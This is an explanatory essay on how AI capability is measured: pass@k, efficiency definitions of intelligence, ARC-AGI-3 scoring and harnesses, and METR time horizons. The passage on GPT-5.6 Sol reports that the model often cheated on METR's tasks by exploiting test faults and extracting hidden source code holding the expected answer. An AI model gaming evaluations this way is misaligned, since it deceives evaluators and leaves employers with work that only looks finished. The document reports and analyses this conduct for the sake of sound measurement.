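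A computer can check some kinds of answer, such as a program that has to pass a set of tests. Without such a check, repeated sampling needs a method such as majority voting to choose an answer, according to *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025). Voting works if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

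An average success rate also doesn't show how many problems a model has any chance of solving. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem, while another always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. Both average 10% with one attempt at each problem. With 100 attempts at each, the first solves nearly all of them, while the second still solves 10%.

Predicting the result of many attempts from a few is risky. A model that fails a problem 100 times might have no chance of solving it, or it might have a one-in-a-thousand chance, since a model with that chance fails 100 times in a row about 90% of the time. Given 10,000 attempts, a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance would almost certainly succeed. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves more generally that n attempts per problem, even on an unlimited number of problems, cannot establish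 the success rate for more than n attempts without further assumptions about how difficulty varies. Researchers have fitted curves that extend much further, but the data cannot confirm the assumptions behind them.

The number of attempts can also change which of two models looks better. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. This training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering the share of problems it solves at least once in 256 attempts, because the model becomes more reliable on some problems and loses its occasional successes on others. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) calls coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts, the primary measure of a model's reasoning capacity, but a person who will read only one answer has more reason to care about the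 single-attempt rate.

Varying a model's attempts can help more than adding copies of the same attempt. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested a penalty designed to make a model's answers differ. With the penalty, the model solved 54% of 61 school mathematics problems that it had never solved with ordinary sampling. The penalty added nothing on problems the model already solved in more than 35% of attempts. With ten attempts, a small rise from zero in the success rate per attempt increases the chance that at least one succeeds by about ten times as much. The same rise from 90% adds almost nothing, because one of the other attempts would almost certainly have succeeded.

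Better models also gain more from repetition, at least on one set of programming problems. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits the success rate Q after k attempts with

−log Q = c / k^b,

where c and b depend on the model's training compute. The exponent b is larger for models with more training, so each doubling of k shrinks −log Q by a larger factor. Extra attempts therefore do not replace training at a fixed rate, as extra search roughly did in Jones's Hex programs.

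Repeated sampling runs many short attempts side by side, so they can't use each other's results the way a long chain of reasoning can use its own earlier results. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) therefore warns against treating scores from longer reasoning and from repeated sampling as the same measurement.

### Copies multiplied by speed

Some forecasts of AI progress combine speed and numbers in a single figure. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about an imaginary AI company, describes a workforce equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each running 30 times as fast. Multiplying gives 1.5 million programmers. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Even one million copies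 would equal 10 million to 100 million geniuses by the same arithmetic.

Multiplying the number of copies by their speed measures labour, and neither *AI 2027* nor Amodei expects progress to rise in proportion to it. In *AI 2027*, the equivalent of 1.5 million programmers makes algorithmic progress only four times as fast, because of bottlenecks and diminishing returns. Amodei expects 50 to 100 years of progress in biology to take 5 to 10 years, a tenfold acceleration. Both forecasts assume that each copy is at least as good as the best people, so neither relies on many weak minds adding up to a strong one.

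The product of speed and the number of workers also doesn't show how long it takes to finish steps that must be done in order. A programmer working 30 times as fast as an ordinary one can finish a year of such steps in about 12 days. A team of 30 ordinary programmers has the same product but would still need a year.

Yudkowsky objects to the same multiplication for people. Seven billion people, each with 10^14 synapses firing 100 times a second, perform nearly 10^26 operations per second. But most people are not scientists, and scientists spend much of their time on other work or on learning what others already know. He concludes that an AI might need far less computation than humanity's total to compete with it. However, the same discount for wasted and repeated work has to apply to the total for AI copies.

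Evidence from 2026 suggests this discount is still large. In September, Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once, but no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. If each agent had done as much useful work as a researcher, and progress had risen in proportion to labour, any company with fewer than 30,000 researchers would have more than doubled its pace.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap in software development, also in September 2026. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases by only 30%. A standard formula, Amdahl's law, shows how such a gap can arise. If a fraction f of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes

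1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times as fast. A rise of 180% makes s equal to 2.8, and the whole job becomes 1.3 times as fast if f is about 0.36. In that case, even instant coding would make releases only about 1.56 times as frequent. The calculation is only illustrative, because 180% is the highest estimate and more coding activity is not the same as faster coding. Some of the extra code may have been of little use.

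Defenders can reply that the forecasts already allow for bottlenecks, and that bottlenecks change. Yudkowsky argues that when thinking becomes cheap, investors will put more money into whatever else holds up progress. He adds that laboratories that close at night must depend more on their researchers' thinking than on their instruments. He accepts that astronomy is different, since astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time. He also accepts that better instruments take longer to build than better software.

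One of his examples has since been partly tested. He thought molecular nanotechnology was likely to follow very soon if computation alone could predict protein structures. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved structure prediction for single proteins in 2020, but nobody had built the technology he described by 2026. This does not refute him, because he was imagining a much more capable system that could also put the predictions to use, but it does show that removing one bottleneck may expose others.

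The other reply is that the agents of 2026 are not yet equal to the best human researchers, so having many of them cannot test a forecast about agents that are. *AI 2027* forecast an acceleration of only 50% in early 2026, rising to fourfold only in 2027, and Anthropic's finding is compatible with a gain of 50%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which envisages a century of technological progress in a few years, is also about AI that can accelerate research.

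This reply defends the forecasts, but it implies that 30,000 weaker agents do not equal 30,000 researchers, so the simple product cannot measure today's systems. It also makes the forecasts easier to test. If companies run large numbers of agents that match their best researchers on individual projects, and progress still does not accelerate severalfold, bottlenecks will be a more likely explanation than the agents' quality.

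## Efficiency as a definition of intelligence

Some researchers define intelligence as the result a system achieves divided by the resources it uses. Adding speed or copies increases those resources. By this definition, examining 200 million positions per second counts against Deep Blue, because Kasparov played about as well while examining far fewer.

Researchers disagree about whether a definition of intelligence should mention resources. Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* quotes several definitions from a catalogue of 71 that the AI researcher Shane Legg compiled. Kurzweil's definition requires a system to make the best use of limited resources, including time. Legg's own definition, written with Marcus Hutter, mentions only "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

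### McCarthy's proposal to limit computation

John McCarthy reviewed Monty Newborn's book on computer chess in *AI as Sport* (1997), which *Science* published less than a month after Deep Blue's victory. He wrote that a machine needed many millions of times as much computing as a person to play at this level. He blamed this on how little researchers understood about the principles of AI.

The mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. McCarthy complained that chess programmers had acted like geneticists who bred fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies.

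McCarthy described three ways people save computation. They consider only promising moves. They also reject a move that resembles one they have already found to be bad, unless something in the position has changed. An early Soviet program did this too, but later programs rejected the same moves millions of times. Finally, people divide the board into regions, analyse each one, and then consider how they interact. McCarthy imagined chess on a board of 8 by 32 squares. He expected that people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but that the programs of 1997 would be unable to search deeply.

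McCarthy believed that champion-level play was possible with "enormously less computation" than Deep Blue used. He proposed that tournaments severely limit computation, perhaps to one second per move on the same type of machine, so that programmers would concentrate on better ideas.

McCarthy was right about the computation. Stockfish 8 needs to examine about 83,000 positions per move to play at Kasparov's level, while Deep Blue examined about 23 billion. Stockfish 8 could therefore reach that level within McCarthy's limit on a machine that examined 83,000 positions per second.

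McCarthy was only partly right about how programs would reduce computation. Stockfish does search selectively, but its programmers did not need to make it divide the board into regions. McCarthy thought that such division was "absolutely necessary" for Go, yet programs trained by AlphaZero's method far surpassed human players although nobody programmed them to do it. Their networks may have learned to do something similar, but KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups suggests that any such ability is unreliable.

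A limit on computation during a game also favours programs that do their work beforehand, such as Shannon's dictionary of correct moves, which would need only one lookup per turn. McCarthy's comparison with people also depends on counting positions rather than instructions. Moravec's estimates give Kasparov 33 times as many instructions per second as Deep Blue.

### Optimization power in bits

McCarthy could compare resources directly because Deep Blue and Kasparov played about equally well. To compare systems that achieve different results, one also needs a measure of the result. Yudkowsky proposed one in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). He ranks all the possible outcomes by the system's own preferences and counts those at least as good as the one it achieved. The fraction of outcomes that qualify shows how small a target the system hit. In bits,

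optimization power = −log2(outcomes at least as good / all outcomes).

Suppose ten on-off switches control a lamp, which gives 1,024 possible settings. Four settings light the lamp fully, and each of the rest gives a different, lower brightness. A system whose goal is a bright lamp and that lights it fully has hit a target of 4 in 1,024, or 1 in 256, which is 8 bits. Each halving of the target would add one bit.

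The number of bits depends on what would have happened anyway. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* compares outcomes with a default distribution, which can represent the outcomes expected if the system did not act. If the lamp had a one in four chance of lighting fully by itself, the same result would count as only 2 bits.

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* summarises this as optimization power divided by the resources needed, or by the amount of earlier optimization that went into making the system. "Cross-domain" means that the system must succeed at many kinds of task. Without this requirement, a thermostat would count as highly intelligent, because it keeps a room at the right temperature with almost no computation.

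In the lamp example, suppose system A works out how the switches interact and lights the lamp fully after 16 tries. System B picks settings at random and needs 256 tries, the average for that method. Both achieve 8 bits, so A gets 0.5 bits per try and B gets about 0.03, which makes A 16 times as efficient.

But dividing bits by tries is misleading when the results differ. A system that picks one setting at random and stops achieves about 1.4 bits on average. At 1.4 bits per try, it looks nearly three times as intelligent as A, even though it uses the same method as B and only stops sooner. Each extra bit requires about twice as many random tries, so the ratio favours systems that make few tries.

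The equal-performance ratio avoids this by fixing the result and comparing only the resources needed to reach it. A then needs a sixteenth as many tries as B, and the system that stops after one guess gets no score unless that guess happens to light the lamp fully. But the ratio gives no single number for systems that reach different results.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's definition leaves out resources. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, calls it the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. Legg and Hutter made it precise in 2007 by adding up an agent's results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

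Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore counts eight times as much as one with a 13-bit program. This weighting reflects a preference for simple explanations, but the sum still includes environments of every complexity.

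The formula has no term for computation, so minimax at a given search depth would get the same score with or without alpha-beta pruning, even though pruning saves a great deal of computation. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed, gets the highest score. It considers every possible program that could explain its observations, which no real computer can do.

Researchers can only approximate an agent's score under Legg and Hutter's definition, for example by testing the agent on a sample of simple environments, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. According to the LessWrong Wiki, Legg and Hutter consider their definition practical as well as objective, but this limitation makes "practical" hard to accept literally.

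Legg and Hutter considered adding a limit on resources and decided that it would be either superfluous or wrong. They argued that if limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, they already affect what an agent can achieve, and that if someone discovered a way to compute without those limits, it would be odd to deny that a machine using it was intelligent. A participant in *How to measure optimisation power* similarly argues that Yudkowsky's measure already accounts for computing time and memory.

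This is convincing for chess with a clock, where a program that thinks too long loses. It does not work for Legg and Hutter's own formula, in which the environment waits for the agent's next action, so a program that takes a million years over each move would score as well as one that takes a second.

### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He thought skill alone was a poor guide, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. For one task and one course of training, his formula is roughly

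skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience).

He then averages over possible courses of training and over tasks. All three of the new terms describe shares of the shortest program that could perform the task at the required level:

- *Priors* are the share of that program's information that the system has before training.
- *Experience* is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, measured on the same scale.
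- *Generalization difficulty* is the share that one could not get from the best possible solution to the training examples.

Suppose the shortest program for a task is 1,000 bits long, and the best solution to the training examples provides 600 of those bits. The remaining 400 give a generalization difficulty of 0.4. System A starts with 100 of the bits and receives 300 in training, so its ratio is 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1. System B reaches the same skill after the same training but starts with 500 bits, so its ratio is 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.5. A therefore counts as twice as intelligent as B on this task.

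If the training examples contain the whole solution, the generalization difficulty is zero and no system gets credit. Memorising answers therefore does not count as intelligence, and Block's conversation machine would not count as intelligent, because it uses only replies that its makers wrote in advance.

Chollet's denominator includes information but not computation. If A needed a billion times as many operations as B to learn from each example, A would still score twice as high. Chollet recognised that one could also count computation, time, energy or risk. A definition based on information measures something different from McCarthy's, and the two definitions can differ on which of two systems is more intelligent.

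### How ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency

Nobody can compute the quantities in Chollet's formula exactly, because they depend on finding shortest programs. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, builds tests that approximate the idea. The foundation wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that it hoped its next test, ARC-AGI-3, would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn.

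ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, describes how the designers controlled the quantities in Chollet's formula. To limit the role of priors, the games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols and require only basic notions, such as that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. Most of the games are secret and unlike the public ones, which is meant to make generalization difficult. The score depends on the number of actions a player takes, which stands in for experience.

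Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, the designers ranked the people who completed it by the number of actions they used and took the upper median as the human baseline. If h is this baseline and a is the number of actions the AI system used, the score for a level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

A system that uses twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that uses ten times as many actions scores 1%. The formula as printed allows a level score of up to about 132% (1.15² = 1.3225), but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. Either way, no game can score more than 100%.

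Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose an AI system completes four of them:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | AI system's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% |

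The weighted total is 1 + 0.5 + 3 + 1 = 5.5 out of 15, so the game scores 36.7%. Without the squaring it would score 46.7%. Another rule caps the score at the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15 or 66.7%, so that very efficient play on early levels cannot make up for failing later ones. The overall result is the average over all games.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is well above the human average. The 100% baseline comes only from people who completed each level, whereas the average also includes those who did not. When the foundation says that people can solve every game, it means that at least two testers completed each one. The foundation also rejected games that people found too hard, so the test covers tasks chosen partly because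 people do well on them.

### From 0.50% to 99.9%

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private set of 55 games, at 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

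A harness is the software that connects the model to the game. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long histories into summaries. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
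|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness made more difference than the reasoning setting. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same harness. With the Standard harness, scores have risen from 0.50% to 62.7% since March.

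OpenAI had found a similar effect with its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarized older messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

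Which harness is fair depends on the comparison. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. But human testers could remember their earlier reasoning, so the Provider Adapter seems closer to how people played. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that are available to all users and weren't developed for this test. He excludes harnesses that contain knowledge of the test, since scores with them would partly measure the intelligence of the people who wrote them. For example, a specially built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another the model scored 0% with or without it.

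With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model figures out how a game works, it usually needs about as few actions as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world.

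### Which resource counts

AlphaZero was more efficient than Stockfish in positions examined but less efficient in arithmetic operations. A definition of intelligence as efficiency must therefore specify the resource, because these two measures rank the programs in opposite orders.

ARC Prize measures efficiency by counting actions, because a person and a program can press the same keys in the same game. The paper describes action efficiency as a single measure that covers data, time, computation and risk. This is reasonable for data and risk, since each action reveals something and may end the game. But the measure leaves out computation. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, reasoning time and code that runs outside the game don't add to the action count.

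The score therefore penalises brute force only when the agent uses actions in the game to carry it out. An agent that has worked out the rules can build its own model of the game, try a million sequences there, and then play the shortest one that works. In a separate test that let Astra run code, it wrote search programs and simulated game states. If chess were scored this way, Deep Blue and Kasparov would each use one action per move, and Deep Blue's search of 200 million positions per second would not affect the comparison.

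ARC Prize can reply that it wants to measure how much experience a system needs to learn something new, and that other tests already measure computation. It also reports the cost of each run alongside the score, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* calls the relation between cost and performance a key measure of efficiency. The foundation therefore measures two resources, only one of which counts toward the score.

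### Training and evolution

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* argued that playing checkers must require no optimization power, because a program can play provably correct checkers from the usual starting position by mechanically following a known solution. Yudkowsky's measure does not imply this, because it depends on the outcome and not on how mechanically a system reaches it. Someone also had to work out the solution before the program could follow it.

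Yudkowsky's definition allows one to count that earlier work, and Chollet's includes the resulting knowledge as priors. For people, the earlier work includes evolution. Cotra estimated that all the brains in our evolutionary past performed about 10^41 operations, while training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26. If both totals count, the machine needed about 1/200 trillionth of the computation the human did. But Grok 4 learned from text that people wrote, so one could argue that its total should also include human evolution.

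Chollet handles this by considering how much useful information a system starts with, regardless of how much computation produced it. A test can then limit the advantage by using only knowledge that both people and machines are likely to have, as ARC-AGI-3 tries to do. But developers may train models on similar tasks. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier version of ARC, the model's reasoning matched numbers to the correct colours, although the instructions did not explain this code. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the training data contained many ARC tasks.

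ARC-AGI-3 uses secret games with new rules to reduce this problem. Its designers compared new games with existing ones and considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. But counting actions doesn't measure how much a model has practised on other games, or how many video games a human tester has played.

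### Cheaper and faster chips

If the resource is money, a program counts as more intelligent whenever the price of computing falls. Halving the price would double its result per dollar even though the program does exactly what it did before. Similarly, if the resource is time, running the same program on a faster chip makes it count as more intelligent. Richard Kennaway, commenting on MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012), suggested that optimization should be a rate in bits per second, but then noted that this would make it proportional to clock speed, although speeding up a desk calculator a billion times would not make it intelligent.

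Defenders of the efficiency definition can count operations, actions or information instead of time or money, since none of these changes when the same program runs on a faster or cheaper chip. They can also distinguish the resources a system needs from the resources it has. Someone who can solve a problem for $5 does not become less intelligent after receiving a million dollars, because solving it still costs $5.

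Counting operations makes the definition less useful for people, however, because estimates of how many operations the brain performs vary by a factor of 10,000. Energy is easier to measure for both people and programs. But a program needs less energy on a more efficient chip, so its intelligence would again depend on the hardware. One could accept this and apply the measure to a program and its hardware together, as we do with a person and their brain.

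### Systems that win on different resources

Suppose system A learns a game in 100 actions and 10 hours of computing, while system B takes 50 actions and 40 hours. Which is more efficient depends on how actions are weighed against computing. If an action counts as v hours of computing, A's total is 100v + 10 hours and B's is 50v + 40. The totals are equal when v is 0.6, so A is more efficient if an action counts as less than 36 minutes of computing, and B is if it counts as more.

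One response is to rank one system above another only when it uses no more of any resource and less of at least one. This needs no exchange rate, but it leaves A and B unranked. Another is to choose a single resource, as ARC-AGI-3 does, though the ranking then describes only that kind of efficiency. A third is to set an exchange rate for a particular purpose. For example, B is the better choice in a game where each action might destroy an expensive robot, while A is better if actions are harmless and computing is scarce.

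An exchange rate can determine which system to use, but it makes intelligence depend on the needs of the person choosing. If robots became cheaper, A could overtake B without either system changing, the same problem that falling chip prices caused. The comparison between people and Astra is a real case of this kind. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used about half as many actions per level as the human baseline, but at maximum effort it cost about $315 per game, compared with roughly $13 for a human tester.

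## Human time and money as common units

The operations that a brain or a new AI model performs are hard to count. A person's time on a task is easy to measure, though, and whoever runs an AI system gets a bill for it. Many evaluators therefore compare people and AI systems by how long a task takes people or how much it costs, ignoring what happens inside either one.

The best-known measure in human hours comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it because high scores on existing tests left it unclear what AI systems could do in practice. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR explains that it chose task length because AI agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many steps together than carrying out single steps, and because the time experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether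 a model would succeed.

### How METR fits a time horizon

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which it predicts the model will succeed half the time. To measure length, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes a task in one hour and another in four, its length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.

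METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. One can write the curve as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the Elo formula with the logarithm of task length in place of the opponent's rating.

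For OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's original figures of 2 hours 17 minutes for the 50% horizon and 25 minutes for the 80% horizon. So h is 137 minutes, and setting P(25) to 0.8 makes k about 0.81. The curve predicts that GPT-5 will succeed at about 26% of eight-hour tasks. Doubling a task's length lowers GPT-5's chances about as much as raising an opponent's rating by 98 Elo points would.

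The horizon comes from the whole curve, not from the longest task a model has completed. It also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance at every task of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI methods, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar and shows nothing about reliability. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. This supports the growth trend, but the length of the horizon still depends on the success rate required. Extrapolating GPT-5's curve to 99% success shortens its horizon from over two hours to about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many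 more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### What a 16-hour horizon leaves out

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The longest horizon was by then about 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer ones. The 16 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A model with a 16-hour horizon cannot necessarily replace 16 hours of a person's work on every task.

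The horizon depends heavily on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other tasks, including self-driving and using a computer through its screen. METR (2026) reported that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. If that gap held for a model with a 16-hour software horizon, its horizon for visual computer use would be 10 to 24 minutes. METR also put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, compared with about two hours for software.

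The 16 hours are also specific to the people METR timed, who were skilled but new to each task, like freelancers on their first day. Someone who already knows the project might finish the same task much sooner. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. When METR had people judge the whole result instead, AI agents did substantially worse.

In *Against the METR graph*, the writer Nathan Witkin argues that these problems make the measure almost uninformative. He points out that the tasks rarely involve other people or serious consequences for mistakes, and that METR timed a small and biased sample of workers. The biased sample affects the hours themselves more than comparisons between models. If every worker took twice as long as a typical professional, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the ratio between any two models' horizons would stay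 the same. If the percentage error grew with task length, that ratio would change too, and the evidence for long tasks is limited. When METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

That enlargement of the task set shows how much a ratio of horizons can depend on the tasks. With the old set, GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes and a late-2023 version of GPT-4 had one of 8.5 minutes, a ratio of 16 to one. With the new set, the horizons were 214 and 3.6 minutes, a ratio of 59 to one. METR attributed the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance.

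Equal ratios between time horizons may not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks using a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. Tasks that took people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that took 30, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale, so none can show that one improvement was larger than another.

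### GPT-5.6 Sol and the November update

METR's method needs tasks that a model fails, because successes alone put no upper limit on the horizon. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June 2026. METR (2026) found that the model often cheated, meaning that it exploited faults in the test or used forbidden methods instead of solving the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its horizon depended mostly on how METR scored these attempts:

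| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same attempts. Counting cheating as failure, METR's usual rule, may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval in the middle row extends to more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. For an employer, a cheated result could be worse than a failure, since it may look finished. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

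In November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used a new set of tasks, some much longer and some more open-ended. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so human time is a less certain unit here than it was for shorter tasks.

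Companies' records of their own work give much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. Fitting a METR-style curve to the two October figures, with typical task lengths of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. A 40-hour week is about 18 times the 50% horizon.

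In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, as Faisal reports, the author and investor Ramez Naam put the 80% horizons at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, while estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as high. Naam concludes that such charts badly misrepresent what AI can do at work. The gap is probably real, but its size depends on the choice of 80%. If agents fail a fifth of tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as lacking access to a file, they have no 80% horizon, even if they do very well on the rest. The companies' human times may also assume someone who knows the project, whereas METR's assume a newcomer.

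Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work and judged the results by the standard Epoch expects of its employees rather than by an automatic check. None of the models met that standard, although two of them lead Epoch's general index of AI capability.

### How the budget changes the ratio

A time horizon describes tasks that a model either completes or fails. In much research and engineering, a result can always be improved, so the comparison depends on how long each side keeps working. METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, gave AI agents and human experts the same problems in machine-learning engineering. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per problem. The experts were slightly ahead with eight hours, and scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours, which could cover several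 attempts.

No single ratio describes that comparison, because the ratio of the agents' scores to the experts' changes with the time budget. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, so they made most of their progress early, while the experts gained more from additional time. The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. RE-Bench gives zero points for the starting code that both sides receive. If it gave that code one point instead, every score would rise by one. Scores of 0.4 for the agents and 0.1 for the experts would become 1.4 and 1.1, and the ratio would fall from 4 to about 1.3. The time budget at which the two sides score equally would not change.

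METR has since based a measure on that crossing point. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which a person and an AI system achieve the same improvement. The AI system achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The budget covers labour, the AI system's running costs and the computing needed for experiments.

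METR estimated the human time and money behind improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most active contestants and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods suggested that people spend about 16 hours on each 1% gain in speed, mostly on ideas that fail. At $150 an hour, each 1% gain costs roughly $2,500.

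Six AI models then tried to improve a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 for each run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making the program about 1.5% faster. At the estimated human rate, the same gain would cost $3,750, and $10,000 would pay for a 4% gain. As in RE-Bench, the agents did best relative to humans on small budgets. But METR calls the human cost estimate very uncertain. The estimate is also an average over the contest, so the next 1% gain may cost a person much more than the last 1% did.

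### Anthropic's training-code task

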